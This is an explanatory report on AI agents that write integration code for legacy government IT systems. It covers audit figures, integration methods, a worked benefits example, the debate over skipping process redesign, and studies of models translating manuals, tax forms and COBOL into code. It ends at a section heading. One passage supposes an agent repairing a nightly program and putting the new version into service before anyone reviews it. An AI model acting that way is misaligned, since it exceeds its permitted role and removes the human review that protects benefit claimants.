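# AI agents that write integration code for legacy government IT systems: reliability, oversight and accountability

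## Legacy government systems and the code that connects them

A legacy government system is an old computer system that an agency still uses but finds hard to change, because its technology, its documentation or the staff who understand it are disappearing. Tax offices, pension agencies and health services depend on such systems, usually several, which have to exchange data. Integration code is software that moves data or instructions between systems and translates between their formats and meanings. Programmers have mostly written it by hand, using old manuals and conversations with people who still remember how the systems work.

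Some advocates now argue that AI agents, language models that work through a task in many steps using tools, can take over this work. They say an agent can read the manuals, work out an office's workflow, cope with inconsistent data and write the connecting code, so an agency does not have to redesign its procedures first. Some parts of this claim may be true without the others. Agencies also use this software to help decide who receives a pension and who owes tax, so it matters who would notice a mistake and who would be accountable for it.

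### What counts as legacy, and how much of it there is

The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (2026) defines legacy systems as those whose continued use creates a "persistent, unacceptable burden or risk" and which can no longer be supported or secured effectively or economically. Age alone does not make a system legacy. The definition lists seven criteria, and meeting one is enough. They include the end of supplier support, a lapsed contract, a shortage of people with the right skills, and repeated hardware failures. A system also counts as legacy if it relies on another legacy system, so a new benefits website that cannot work without a 1970s register may be legacy from the day it opens.

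The most detailed American figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, which GAO published in July 2025, covers 69 systems that 24 large agencies listed when each was asked for the three most in need of modernisation. GAO scored each system on 16 attributes, such as age, running cost and security risk. The 11 systems with the highest scores were between about 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used old programming languages such as COBOL, a business language that dates from around 1960. Seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies cannot repair without modernising. The machines themselves are often new. One tax-processing system at the Treasury is 59 years old and ran on year-old hardware, although the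 program and the knowledge of what it does had aged.

The federal government's total spending on legacy systems is unknown because agencies do not have to say which of their systems are legacy. The 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets, on operating and maintaining existing systems in fiscal year 2025. According to the GAO report, that figure includes modern systems in unknown proportion, though it is sometimes presented as the cost of old technology, as in WLRN's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026). Agencies also define "legacy" differently. The Department of Defense applies the term to systems it plans to retire within three years, which, read literally, excludes a very old system with no planned retirement.

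The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. The 2024 figure is based on survey answers and estimates. Individual organisations ranged from 10% to 60%, and about 15% of respondents could not give an estimate. A minister told Parliament in April 2026 that the department had suspended its regular reporting in 2025 because of the burden on other departments (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, 2026). The department then postponed fuller data from June to autumn 2026, according to its *Understanding our digital systems*.

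The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026), a more recent count, found that 195 of the 812 applications at nine agencies (24%) were legacy. Agencies relied on 148 of the 195 as key business applications, and three agencies reported that all their key applications were legacy. The auditors worked from the agencies' own information. Their definition of legacy was narrower than the new British one because it required a product to be at the end of its life or out of support and also to meet a further condition, such as being impractical to update or no longer worth its cost. The British and Australian percentages are therefore similar but measure different things.

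### Why agencies keep them

Officials most often cite a lack of money as the reason for not modernising legacy systems. In 2015 the US defence department planned to modernise its 60-year-old contract management system, but it never did because the funds went to other priorities. In South Australia, 14 of 18 agencies had only some or none of the money they needed to replace their systems. Half of the respondents to the British survey said budgets for repairing legacy systems are frequently spent on something else. The vehicle licensing agency, for example, had to spend its money on changes in electric vehicle policy. Keeping old systems is also expensive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that maintaining a legacy system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern one, and cites the tax authority's COBOL contracts.

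Replacement can also fail. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health record system. It abandoned the first three attempts and paused the fourth in April 2023, after five medical centres had received the new system and veterans and clinicians had complained about it. It has since resumed the fourth attempt. An agency with this kind of experience has a fair reason to leave a working system alone.

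Meanwhile, the people who understand the old systems are leaving. The US tax agency still keeps individual taxpayers' records in the Individual Master File, a system from 1970, and GAO's Dave Hinchman told NPR that schools have not taught its programming language for decades. Written documentation does not replace the lost knowledge. *CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes COBOL systems in which decades of changes have produced intricate internal dependencies and documentation that is incomplete or even misleading. An agent that learns a system from its manuals may therefore rely on descriptions that no longer match the code.

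### How old systems exchange data

The oldest common method is the batch file. One system writes many records to a file at a set time, often at night, and another system reads them all at once. Martin Fowler (2003), in *Integration Styles*, explains that the method has lasted because the people who connect the systems need to know only the file's layout, and each program can change internally as long as the file stays the same. The weakness is that data can be out of date. If a customer system records a change of address in the morning but doesn't export it until night, the billing system may send a bill to the old address that afternoon.

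A shared database removes the delay, because all the programs read and write the same store. It also forces their owners to agree on what the data mean, which can be harder than agreeing on a format. In Fowler's example, a geological database may count each drilled hole as an oil well, whereas a production database counts several holes under one piece of equipment as a single well. Both definitions are right for their own purposes, and converting formats will not reconcile them. Departments also argue over a common database design, and most packaged software works only with its own design.

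An application programming interface (API) defines the requests that a program accepts from other programs and the format of each request and response. Through an API, the benefits office's software can get a person's current address from the register immediately, while the register keeps control of its own data and rules. Requests can fail when the other system is down, however, and many old systems have no API. The British tax authority needs additional software before its COBOL systems can share data this way. Many British public bodies also lack a standard framework and build a separate link for each pair of systems. Connecting every pair among *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten systems and 1,225 for fifty.

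When a legacy system has no API and staff are afraid to change its code, an agency can use robotic process automation (RPA), software that operates another program through its screens as a clerk would. The software logs in, moves to a field, types a value and presses a key, so the old system needs no changes. But it depends on the screen's layout, and if an update moves a field, it may type a date of birth into the wrong box.

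In many offices, staff connect the systems by hand. When applicants for Pension Credit, a British benefit for pensioners on low incomes, fill in the online form, caseworkers type the answers into several separate legacy systems. Child protection workers in South Australia enter the same data twice, government staff in the Canadian province of Alberta copied data between systems, and US tax staff log in to at least eight systems to answer callers' questions. Retyping is slow and produces errors, but the person doing it also interprets the data. A caseworker may know that an empty field in one system means "unmarried" in the other, even if nobody has written that down. A program that takes over the typing needs another source for that rule.

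### A small example: from the register to the benefits system

Suppose that a population register from the 1970s, written in COBOL, holds each resident's name, date of birth and a one-letter status code. A newer benefits system pays a monthly allowance to residents over 67 and needs those three items every night. Both systems identify people by the same person number. One invented resident looks like this on the two sides:

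| Item | Population register | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Person number | 4471902 | 4471902 |
| Name | MUELLER ANNA | Given name: Anna; surname: Mueller |
| Date of birth | 140352 | 1952-03-14 |
| Status | A | Resident |

In outline, the integration code is short:

```
for record in read_extract(tonights_file):
    person = translate(record)
    problem = validate(person)
    if problem:
        send_to_clerk(record, problem)
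    else:
        write_to_benefits(person)
```

The work begins with the extract, a file that the register writes at one in the morning. It contains every record that changed that day, one per line, and a last line with the number of records. The file has no column headings, so the integration code must specify that characters 8 to 37 hold the name and the next six hold the date of birth. Whoever writes the code has to find this out from a manual or from the register's own program.

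Translation then turns each line into the form that the benefits system expects. Rearranging a date is easy, but choosing the century is harder, because a year of "21" may mean 1921 or 2021, and any rule for choosing between them is an assumption. The status code is harder still. Clerks at the register might enter M for "moved" both for people who have gone to another town and for people who have left the country, although the allowance stops only for the second group. M doesn't show which kind of move occurred, so the code must use other information, perhaps a forwarding address, or pass the case to a person.

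The code validates the result before sending it to the benefits system. It compares the number of lines with the count at the end of the file. It also checks that each date exists and is not in the future, that it recognises each status letter, and that the benefits system has a person with that number. If the century rule changes a resident's birth year from 1921 to 2021, the record passes all these checks and the resident, now listed as five years old, loses the allowance.

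The code writes records that pass its checks to the benefits system in a transaction, a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. This prevents a power cut from leaving a new status next to an old date of birth. The code also stores the old value, the new value and the name of the file. It must be safe to run twice, because an operator will eventually run the same file again.

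The remaining records go to a clerk, each with the reason it failed. If more than, say, 2% of the file fails, the whole run stops, since so many failures at once suggest that someone has changed the file's layout. If no file arrives, the code must raise an alarm, because a missing file could otherwise be mistaken for a night with no moves or deaths to record.

### Agents, at build time and at run time

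A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as running code or querying a database. It reads, acts and checks the result, then uses that result in the next step. An agent building the register link might open the manual, find the date layout, write the translation code and run it on a thousand old records. Suppose forty fail because the day of birth is 00. The agent searches the manual again and finds that clerks enter 00 when nobody knows the exact day. It can then ask a person what the benefits system should store, or it can choose the first of the month, which will look like a known date of birth to anyone who reads the record later.

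In build-time use, an agent writes code that people can inspect before it runs, and which then runs without the agent. The register link would be a program like the one above. A programmer would read and approve it, and no language model would take part in the nightly transfer. In run-time use, the agent reads and changes records in live systems, deciding each step as it goes. Every night it would open the file, look at Anna Mueller's record and work out what to write.

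Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, compared the two approaches on 400 tasks in which software had to pick the right function for a request and fill in its details. Their system had a model write the code once, and put the code through security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks. It completed 96% of the tasks with no further use of the model. They also worked out when this pays off. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the break-even number of transactions is

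*n*\* = *G* / (*r* − *c*)

where *G* is the number of tokens it takes to write the code, *r* the number per transaction if a model handles each one, and *c* the number per transaction that the finished code still uses. Here *G* was 9,600 and *c* was zero, and the break-even point came at about 17 transactions, which implies an *r* of roughly 550. A population register would pass that point on its first night.

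Predictability is a bigger difference than cost. Fixed code gives the same output for the same input, so testing it on last year's files is good evidence of how it will handle tomorrow's, if the records are similar. A model may answer the same question differently on different days. Trooskens and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) points out that a model that only writes code can work from a description of the records without seeing the records themselves, which matters for personal data. Validated code can still contain the agent's misunderstandings. If the agent misread the manual and chose the wrong century rule, the finished program will make the same mistake about the same elderly people every night. The paper is therefore too optimistic when it describes validated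 code as free of hallucinations, with only ordinary programming errors left to find and fix.

Some systems combine fixed code with a model. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), fixed code sets the order of the work and a model acts only inside certain steps. Some tasks need this combination. To process 5,680 invoices, many of them poor scans in differing layouts, Trooskens and colleagues used a fixed program that had to call a model to extract the individual fields, and it got about 80% of the key ones right. For the register, fixed code might handle names and dates while a model reads a clerk's free-text note about where someone has moved. An agency can test the fixed part like any other program, but it has to keep monitoring the model's part for as long as it runs.

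Both uses are much smaller jobs than replacing the register, and more plausible ones for an agent, because integration code only has to correctly handle the data it moves. A replacement must reproduce everything the old program does, including rules that nobody remembers. But integration keeps the old register, with its security weaknesses and shrinking pool of experts, and adds another program that depends on the layout of its files.

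Whether an agency uses the agent at build time or at run time determines when a person can intervene. At build time, a reviewer can reject the code before it runs. An auditor who later wants to know why someone's allowance stopped can run the same version of the code on the same file and follow it line by line. At run time, there is no finished program to approve. Someone must either approve each change the agent proposes, which is tedious at a thousand records a night, or limit what the agent may do and later check a log of what it read and did at each step. An agency can also move from the first arrangement toward the second without deciding to, for example when an agent repairs a nightly program after a failure and puts the new version into service before anyone has reviewed the code.

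## The claim that agents make process redesign unnecessary

In the register example, the agency kept its forms, status codes and office procedures and added only software. The usual advice has been to start with process redesign, which means changing the steps, rules, forms or data standards of a public service. Conventional programs follow fixed rules, so if three offices record a change of address in three ways, someone must either choose one way or write a rule for each. Some advocates of AI agents argue that an agent can work with all three, and that the agency therefore does not need to redesign its process.

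### Who makes the claim

Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) make the closest published version of this claim in *The Agentic State*, a whitepaper of the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin. Lead author Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of Estonia. In the chapter on internal workflows, they write that agents can work around inefficiencies "without the need to achieve perfect data integration or process standardisation". They expect agents to make sense of scanned PDFs, handwritten notes, free-text case files and databases with inconsistent layouts, with less data cleaning beforehand. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because an agency that doesn't need "perfect" integration or standardisation could still need a good deal of both.

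Ilves and colleagues base their case partly on the poor record of earlier reforms. Governments have often copied a paper process onto a screen and gained little. Redesigning services by hand is also expensive. Even in Estonia, which is small and digitally advanced, reworking the services around major life events such as the birth of a child cost millions of euros. Ilves and colleagues also consider it unrealistic in some fields to expect every office to adopt the same process.

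Ilves and Kilian released a longer successor paper in October 2025 with more than 20 contributors, including Ukraine's First Deputy Prime Minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. According to *The Agentic State*, a ComplexDiscovery news article about the launch, the new paper describes workflows that organise themselves across agencies and handle exceptions by reasoning about them. Half of its twelve chapters cover what agencies need for this to work, including standardised APIs, machine-readable data and rules on accountability. When a ChinaTalk interviewer read out only the six more exciting topics, Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer who contributed to the paper, said the other six were complicated but important.

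The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes agents that coordinate and improve existing workflows, so an agency does not have to redesign a whole process before automating it. But the same passage states that governments must still redesign processes to get the full benefit. Officials from Berlin, Bavaria and the United Arab Emirates signed a foreword to the report.

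Companies go further, although they mostly write about replacing software. Amazon Science's *How agentic AI helps heal the systems we can’t replace* (2026) describes agents that practise on simulations of old systems with the flaws left in, such as forms that require the same data twice and pages that reset without explanation. In a simulated benefits application, an agent noticed that it had added only one dependant and corrected the omission without starting again. Amazon's researchers expect such an agent to become a "universal API", a single way into many systems that nobody has to replace. They give no error rates. Govix, a start-up, advertises "No replacements. No integrations. No IT projects." in *Agentic infrastructure for government*. It also promises no errors, although in its own product description a clerk reviews a summary of each application.

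Keeping the software and keeping the process are separate decisions. An agency can abolish a form while keeping its 1970s register, and it may still have all the same forms after buying a new one. An agent that reliably enters the same data twice makes the old software easier to keep using, but it also preserves the duplicate entry, which a redesign would probably remove.

### The argument in five steps

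The best argument for the claim starts from what clerks already do. Caseworkers who retype Pension Credit applications into several legacy systems connect those systems every day, and nobody had to standardise the data first. They manage with a manual, some practice and a sense of what the odd entries mean. If people can do this without a redesign, it is clearly possible, and what remains is whether an agent can do it reliably enough and cheaply enough. Set out in full, the argument runs:

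1. Documents and existing code reveal how the system works.
2. An agent can turn them into a correct workflow.
3. The agent can interpret inconsistent data.
4. Its errors are rare, or people catch them cheaply.
5. The agency can therefore skip the redesign.

Amazon's researchers themselves doubt part of step 1. They train agents on a system's behaviour because the documentation is often lost and the screens may be the only faithful record of how the work is done. This helps with quirks that appear on a screen, but a simulation contains only the quirks its builders knew about or managed to copy, and some of the process happens outside the system. Scott Logic, a British software consultancy, points to decisions that depend on spreadsheets, email approvals and undocumented workarounds. For example, if a clerk always phones a colleague before stopping an allowance, that step won't appear in the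 code or on the screen.

Step 2 depends on what "correct" means. Suppose the old benefits program has rounded part-months down for thirty years, while the law says to round them up. A new workflow that copies the program would break the law, but following the law would produce amounts inconsistent with earlier payments. The agent can usefully find and report the discrepancy, but someone in the agency still has to decide what to do about it.

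Some of the inconsistent data in step 3 are easier to handle than others. Rearranging the register's dates is routine, but its status code M does not show whether someone has moved to another town or left the country. Scott Logic gives the example of five systems that hold five different answers about the same customer, leaving an agent no way to know which to trust. This slightly overstates the problem, because an agent might compare dates or find a recent letter. But when none of the records contains the answer, a better model will not recover it. For code M, the register's office would have to start using separate codes for the two kinds of move, which is a small process redesign.

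### What 97 percent accuracy would mean

Ilves and colleagues supply a number for step 4. One of their example goals for an agent is to process routine benefit claims with more than 97 percent accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. At exactly 97 percent, an agency that handles one million claims would get 30,000 wrong.

They do not define accuracy, and the number of errors depends on the definition. If 97 percent is the share of claims with the right final decision, 30,000 claims are decided wrongly. But if it is the accuracy of each of five checks (identity, residence, income, household and amount), and errors in the checks are independent, then only 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent, of claims are free of errors, and roughly 141,000 contain at least one.

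Checking can reduce the number. If *N* is the number of claims, *a* the share that the agent decides correctly and *d* the share of its errors that people catch and correct, the errors that remain are

*E* = *N*(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

With a million claims, 97 percent accuracy and checks that catch 80 percent of the errors, 6,000 wrong decisions remain. The staff time those checks require depends on how well the agent identifies its doubtful cases. At ten minutes per claim, reviewing all million would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working full time for a year, which would use up much of the saving. If the agent instead refers 100,000 claims to reviewers and those include 80 percent of its errors, the work falls to a tenth and reviewers catch 24,000 errors. If its choice of claims is no better than chance, reviewers catch only 3,000 for the same amount of work. An agency cannot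 tell from the overall accuracy figure which result it will get.

Ninety-seven percent accuracy might still be an improvement on staff, who also make mistakes, but Ilves and colleagues give no human error rate for comparison. The pattern of errors may also differ. A tired clerk's mistakes will tend to be scattered across claimants, whereas an agent that has misread one rule about widows' pensions may make the same mistake for every widow. Ilves and colleagues describe their assumptions about reliability as relatively optimistic, and they ask at what point human review becomes an unnecessary overhead. At 97 percent accuracy, an agency that dropped the review would have to accept all 30,000 errors or find another way to catch them.

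The target concerns an agent that decides claims at run time. Agent-written integration code would repeat its mistakes every night, but once somebody notices them, a programmer can correct the rule and rerun the affected files.

### What has to be in place first

The technology chapter of *The Agentic State* is hard to reconcile with the chapter on workflows. In the technology chapter, Ilves and colleagues write that the government's technology must be "redesigned from the ground up" to take advantage of agents, and that most governments are a decade away from good practice even by pre-agent standards. Their requirements include digital identities for people and agents, a catalogue of all government data, a directory of every API, and laws expressed as machine-readable decision tables. They also ask how governments should phase out platforms that cannot offer agents a suitable interface,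 which would include many legacy systems.

The objection that this redesigns software and leaves the process alone is only partly right. Agencies have to agree on common data standards before they can give every person, company and address a standard identifier, and they have to settle how they apply a law before they can turn it into a decision table. This is much of the standardisation that agents were supposed to work around. A more charitable reading is that agents can help with old systems now while governments build better foundations for later. That may well be the intended meaning, but timelines are deliberately left out, so an official with a COBOL register cannot tell which of the two chapters applies to it this year.

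Forrester's *Public Sector*, an undated article from the American research and advisory firm, takes the opposite view. Government clients had asked Forrester whether integration would no longer be a problem they had to solve in two years, and it answered that AI makes the problem worse. An agent needs events, which are messages that tell it something has happened, APIs to fetch more data and carry out its decision, and plain-English definitions of what each event and API means. Forrester considers the separate links between pairs of systems, which are common in the public sector, too low-level for an agent to work out how to use them to reach a goal.

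This is a good argument against using an agent at run time across systems it cannot reach. It is weaker against an agent that writes integration code, since the agency may have assigned it to build the missing API. Forrester also argues that agents cannot spend a few hours experimenting with a confusing API or remember its quirks. But an agent that can run code can experiment and record what it learns in a program or notes, and Amazon trains its agents on quirks to address this problem. Forrester's point about definitions is stronger. When two databases define an oil well differently, as in Fowler's example, an agent can describe the difference, but the owners of the data have to choose which definition a report should use.

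Scott Logic puts modernisation before transformation. It names four obstacles: scattered information, systems with no way to connect to them, brittle processes that depend on what staff know, and unresolved questions of risk and control. It concedes that organisations can begin without a perfect set of systems, and that wholesale replacement is not the goal. It advises them to find and deal with the obstacles that cause the most trouble, perhaps by adding an API to one important platform or simplifying one workflow. In practice, this is close to what Ilves and colleagues propose in their workflow chapter.

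Forrester and Scott Logic both sell advice, and agencies that believe they have integration work to do are likely to buy more of it. Amazon and Govix benefit if agencies believe the opposite. The confidence of all four should therefore count for little on its own, though these interests don't make their reasons wrong.

The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that agents may be able to coordinate across government systems before those systems are fully integrated. In Latin America and the Caribbean, where the bank works with governments, citizens often carry documents between offices because the systems do not communicate. To renew a business licence, for instance, an agent could fetch the registry entry, read the inspection records, check for inconsistencies and pass only the difficult cases to an official.

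Much of the bank's case depends on the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard from 2024 for connecting AI systems to tools and data. The protocol can greatly reduce the number of connections needed. If ten different agents each had to reach twenty systems, they would need 200 custom connections, but a shared protocol would require only 30 connectors, one for each agent and one for each system. Someone still has to write the connector for each legacy system, and the protocol does not define what M means in the register. The bank accepts these limits. It presents agents as a complement to interoperability work, the effort to let systems exchange and use one another's data, and it still tells governments to redesign processes so that agents can work with them.

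### Starting without redesign, and never redesigning

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the weaker claim, that an agency can start without redesign, with the stronger claim, that it never needs to redesign. Only the vendors' slogans come close to the stronger claim. The World Economic Forum and the Inter-American Development Bank defend versions of the weaker one, and Scott Logic largely accepts it. Lewis (2026) also largely accepts it in *AI in government*, a critical reply from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, to *The Agentic State*. Lewis recommends small pilots in lower-risk work and includes data integration and cleaning among the examples.

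The stronger claim would fail even if steps 1 to 4 were all true, because agencies redesign processes for two different reasons. One is to make the work regular enough for software to handle, and agents may well reduce the need for that. The other is to improve the service by removing steps that take up people's time and achieve nothing, which is still worth doing even if an agent can perform those steps perfectly.

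Lewis's example is the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps paper retirement records underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. The office could use AI to extract data from scanned files, but if staff still have to find and handle the paper, a retiree will wait almost as long as before. The arithmetic is simple. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and a tool makes that step *s* times faster, the new total is

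(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

of the old one. Suppose a case takes 60 days and extracting the data accounts for six of them. Even a tool that does the extraction instantly leaves 54 days. Mandatory approvals by several offices have the same effect. On the other hand, if a case takes ten days and nine of them are a queue for retyping, an agent could remove most of the delay with no redesign at all. An agency can measure where the time goes before it buys anything, and the answer will tell it more than the general debate does.

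Starting early may make a later redesign easier, because problems an agent has in its first week, such as with the code M, show staff what is worth changing. *Modernise without the big bang*, by Thoughtworks, another consultancy, reports that when Australian public bodies tried to use AI, they discovered inconsistent formats, missing fields and old workarounds, and their staff became more willing to fix the data at the source.

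Agent-written workarounds may also make redesign less likely. Each one is another program that depends on the old steps, so the agency has to rewrite it when the steps change. Clerks complain about typing the same data twice. When an agent takes over the typing, the complaints stop but the duplicate step remains. *Learning as infrastructure* (Ballesteros, 2025) describes a similar pattern in the early years of e-government, when most administrations put their paper forms online instead of redesigning the services behind them.

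## Turning manuals and rules into code

The argument for skipping process redesign depends on documents and existing code showing how a system works. An agent that writes integration code therefore has to start by reading them, and it will often find several conflicting descriptions of the same rule.

### Law, manual, code and practice

The law consists of statutes and regulations, which an agency's policy manual translates into instructions for staff. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes an example from California, where one division of a state manual turns federal and state requirements for food assistance into detailed administrative rules. Programmers based the existing code on their interpretation of the manual, or of an earlier edition. Practice is how staff handle real cases, including the workarounds they enter when the program would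 otherwise produce a wrong result.

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain that runs from legislation through regulations, guidance and forms to software. Each step adds detail, has less legal authority than the one before, and can introduce mistakes. An amendment to the legislation may take years to reach the software.

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example also pays a heating supplement. The law grants it to residents over 67 who live alone. The manual defines living alone as being the only adult registered at an address, and the old benefits program applies the same definition. In 1994 a head of department sent staff a memo saying that a live-in carer does not count as a second adult. Nobody added this to the manual or changed the program. When the other adult is a carer, clerks type "1" as the number of adults at the address, and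 new clerks learn this from their colleagues.

The agency now asks an agent to replace the typing with data from the population register. The agent reads the manual and writes:

```
def heating_supplement(person, register):
    adults = register.count_adults(person.address)
    return person.age > 67 and adults == 1
```

When a carer moves in with Anna Mueller, who is 74, the register lists two adults and she loses the supplement. No check fails, because both people's records are correct. Any tests the agent derives from the manual will treat stopping the payment as correct. The old program contains the same rule, so reading it would not have helped. The exception existed only in the memo and in what the clerks typed, and the new link has removed the typing. Alberta's government has recorded staff at their screens to derive requirements. Doing that here would capture the "1" but perhaps not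 the reason for it.

### A real exception outside the main text

In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) measured the effect of a real exception of this kind. South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium enterprise in 2015, which made some firms too large to qualify. An addendum to the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The addendum is at the end of the decree, outside the main text, among many others that have expired.

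Bae had language models write programs that decide a firm's status, and compared the results with the statuses that listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. For firms that the addendum covered, code by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 35% of the disclosures for 2015 when the model had only the main provisions. Giving the same model the addendum as well raised agreement to 94%.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better without the addendum, but most of its programs applied the wrong provision. They used an input field showing whether each firm had qualified before 2015 to apply a three-year grace period for firms that outgrow the limits, which happened to give the same answer as the correct provision for the first few years. A test on cases from those years would have missed the error. When Bae removed the field, agreement for the covered firms fell from 78% to 51%.

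Even the version of the rules that Bae coded by hand, with the addendum, matched only 89% of 10,901 disclosures. In a sample of the mismatches, about a third seemed to involve ownership requirements that the program left out. Some disclosures may also be wrong, because companies assess their own status.

### The Georgetown experiments

Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute ran the most detailed experiments with benefit manuals between June 2024 and February 2025. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports the results. The researchers used policies from seven US states for SNAP, which provides food assistance, and Medicaid, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes. They mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, but also asked the ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots general eligibility questions.

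In one experiment, GPT-4o received the official manuals through retrieval, in which software finds the passages that best match a question and passes them to the model. Two people who were not experts in the states' policies scored 228 answers from 1 to 5. Average accuracy ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 across the states and programmes, but average completeness ranged only from 1.7 to 3.2. Omissions are a bigger problem in code than in conversation, because a program that leaves out an exception to a rule behaves as if the exception did not exist.

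In another experiment, the model filled in a template of rules, such as income limits for each family size, and the researchers compared its values with ones they had taken from the manuals by hand. From memory, GPT-4o got none of the income and asset limits right in the three states tested. With retrieval, it got almost every category right. One exception was the certification period in Georgia, where the relevant passage was missing from the document collection and the model supplied a wrong value. A newer model might be more likely to report the gap, but it could not reliably give the correct value without the passage.

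In the last experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a program that decides whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. They gave it an excerpt from the manual that they had checked for completeness, so any omissions would come from the model. They tried a short prompt; a detailed prompt with instructions on inputs, logic and testing; and a three-step process in which the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program) and then wrote the code. They had no test cases from policy experts, so they judged the programs by hand on criteria such as correct output and coverage of the rules.

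The detailed prompt worked best, but its output was still only partly correct. The short prompt produced a program that collected too little information. It never asked for an applicant's school status, which one rule depended on. The step-by-step method was less effective than the detailed prompt because errors accumulated from one step to the next, although the researchers had expected it to help. Its summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register but omitted the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The pseudocode then exempted every caretaker, regardless of whom they cared for. The final program did not run, which made the failure visible, but the same omission would have been harder to notice in a program that ran.

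### Newer models on tax forms and statutes

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and later models write much better code. Han and colleagues had seven models translate US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with a separate function for each cell of a form. They tested the programs on returns that accountants had written and the models had not seen.

They also tested two ways of repairing a program after a first attempt, using a different set of returns with known answers. In self-debugging, the model revises the program based on the results of running it. In localised repair, the system finds each cell with a wrong value and has the model rewrite only the function for that cell. The table gives the percentage of 2025 tax-year returns with at least one wrong cell.

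| Model | First attempt | After self-debugging | After localised repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.0 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 82.5 | 62.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Known answers help a great deal, but repair can introduce errors. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6 made no errors at first but got 14% of returns wrong after self-debugging. A few wrong cells can also make many returns wrong. After localised repair on the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got 91% of cells right but only 35% of returns, mainly because it had mistranslated the line that computes the refund.

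Tax forms are close to the easiest material an agency could offer. The tax authority writes them for ordinary people, numbers every step and updates them in one document every year. A benefit manual with thirty years of amendments has none of these advantages. GPT-6's perfect score also calls for caution, because the test returns covered only about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take for different cases, such as widowed taxpayers. Rules for people in unusual circumstances are the most likely to have gone untested.

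Results on other legal material are less encouraging. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), Claude turned legal reasoning problems into code for a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements. All of the code ran after a round of fixes, but 25.5% of the answers were still wrong. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models look up statutes during the task, which is closer to how an agent would work. This improved the best results on hard cases, but weaker models often got worse at numerical tasks, and models can still miss the rule they need in a long, cross-referenced text. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), a study by a company that sells a rules engine, found that Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on one set of nested exceptions fell from 10% to 1.5% within about a month, though the model's name did not change.

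The improvement is welcome, but it means an agency cannot assume that last month's test results still apply to the model it is using today. Code that a model has already written does not change when the model changes.

### Recovering rules from old code

When an agency does not trust its manual, an agent can try to recover the rules from the program. The difficulty in COBOL is that a program's instructions and the definitions of its data are in separate places. Here is an invented fragment:

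```
01  MONTHLY-INCOME    PIC 9(4).
...
MOVE DECLARED-INCOME TO MONTHLY-INCOME
IF MONTHLY-INCOME < INCOME-LIMIT
    MOVE "Y" TO ELIGIBLE
END-IF
```

A model might summarise the instructions as "The program compares the applicant's monthly income with the limit and approves the application if the income is lower." This summary leaves out the effect of `PIC 9(4)`, though it seems complete. `PIC 9(4)` limits the field to four digits, so an income of 10,250 loses its first digit and becomes 250, and the program approves the applicant. New code based on the summary would refuse the same person. That may well be the right result, but nobody would have decided on the change, because readers of the summary would not know about it.

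Lin and colleagues built CoSTAR to keep such constraints in summaries of COBOL sections, the named blocks into which programmers divide a program's instructions. Little COBOL with good descriptions is public, so they began with about 11,000 ordinary programming exercises. A model wrote a COBOL program for each, and they kept the 3,764 that compiled and passed every test. For each section, software then looked up the definition of every data item the section uses. A large model described these definitions in words, including risks such as lost digits, then analyzed the constraints and logic and wrote a summary. Another model filtered out summaries that omitted a constraint the analysis had identified. Lin and colleagues used the results to train small models that a company can run on its own machines.

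Three engineers, each with more than ten years of COBOL experience, rated summaries of 200 sections of code from a company's real systems without knowing which model had written them. CoSTAR's small model scored 3.08 out of 4 for completeness, against 2.85 for the much larger general model the company was using. A score of 3 means the summary covers the main behaviour and most of the essential information, so even the better model's typical summary left out something a programmer would need. Because the code could not leave the company's machines, the comparison shows little about what the strongest commercial models could do.

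Code shows what a program does but not whether anyone intended it, and better summaries would not fix that. A four-digit limit on an income field might be a legal ceiling or a way to save storage in 1975.

### Having the agent look for conflicts

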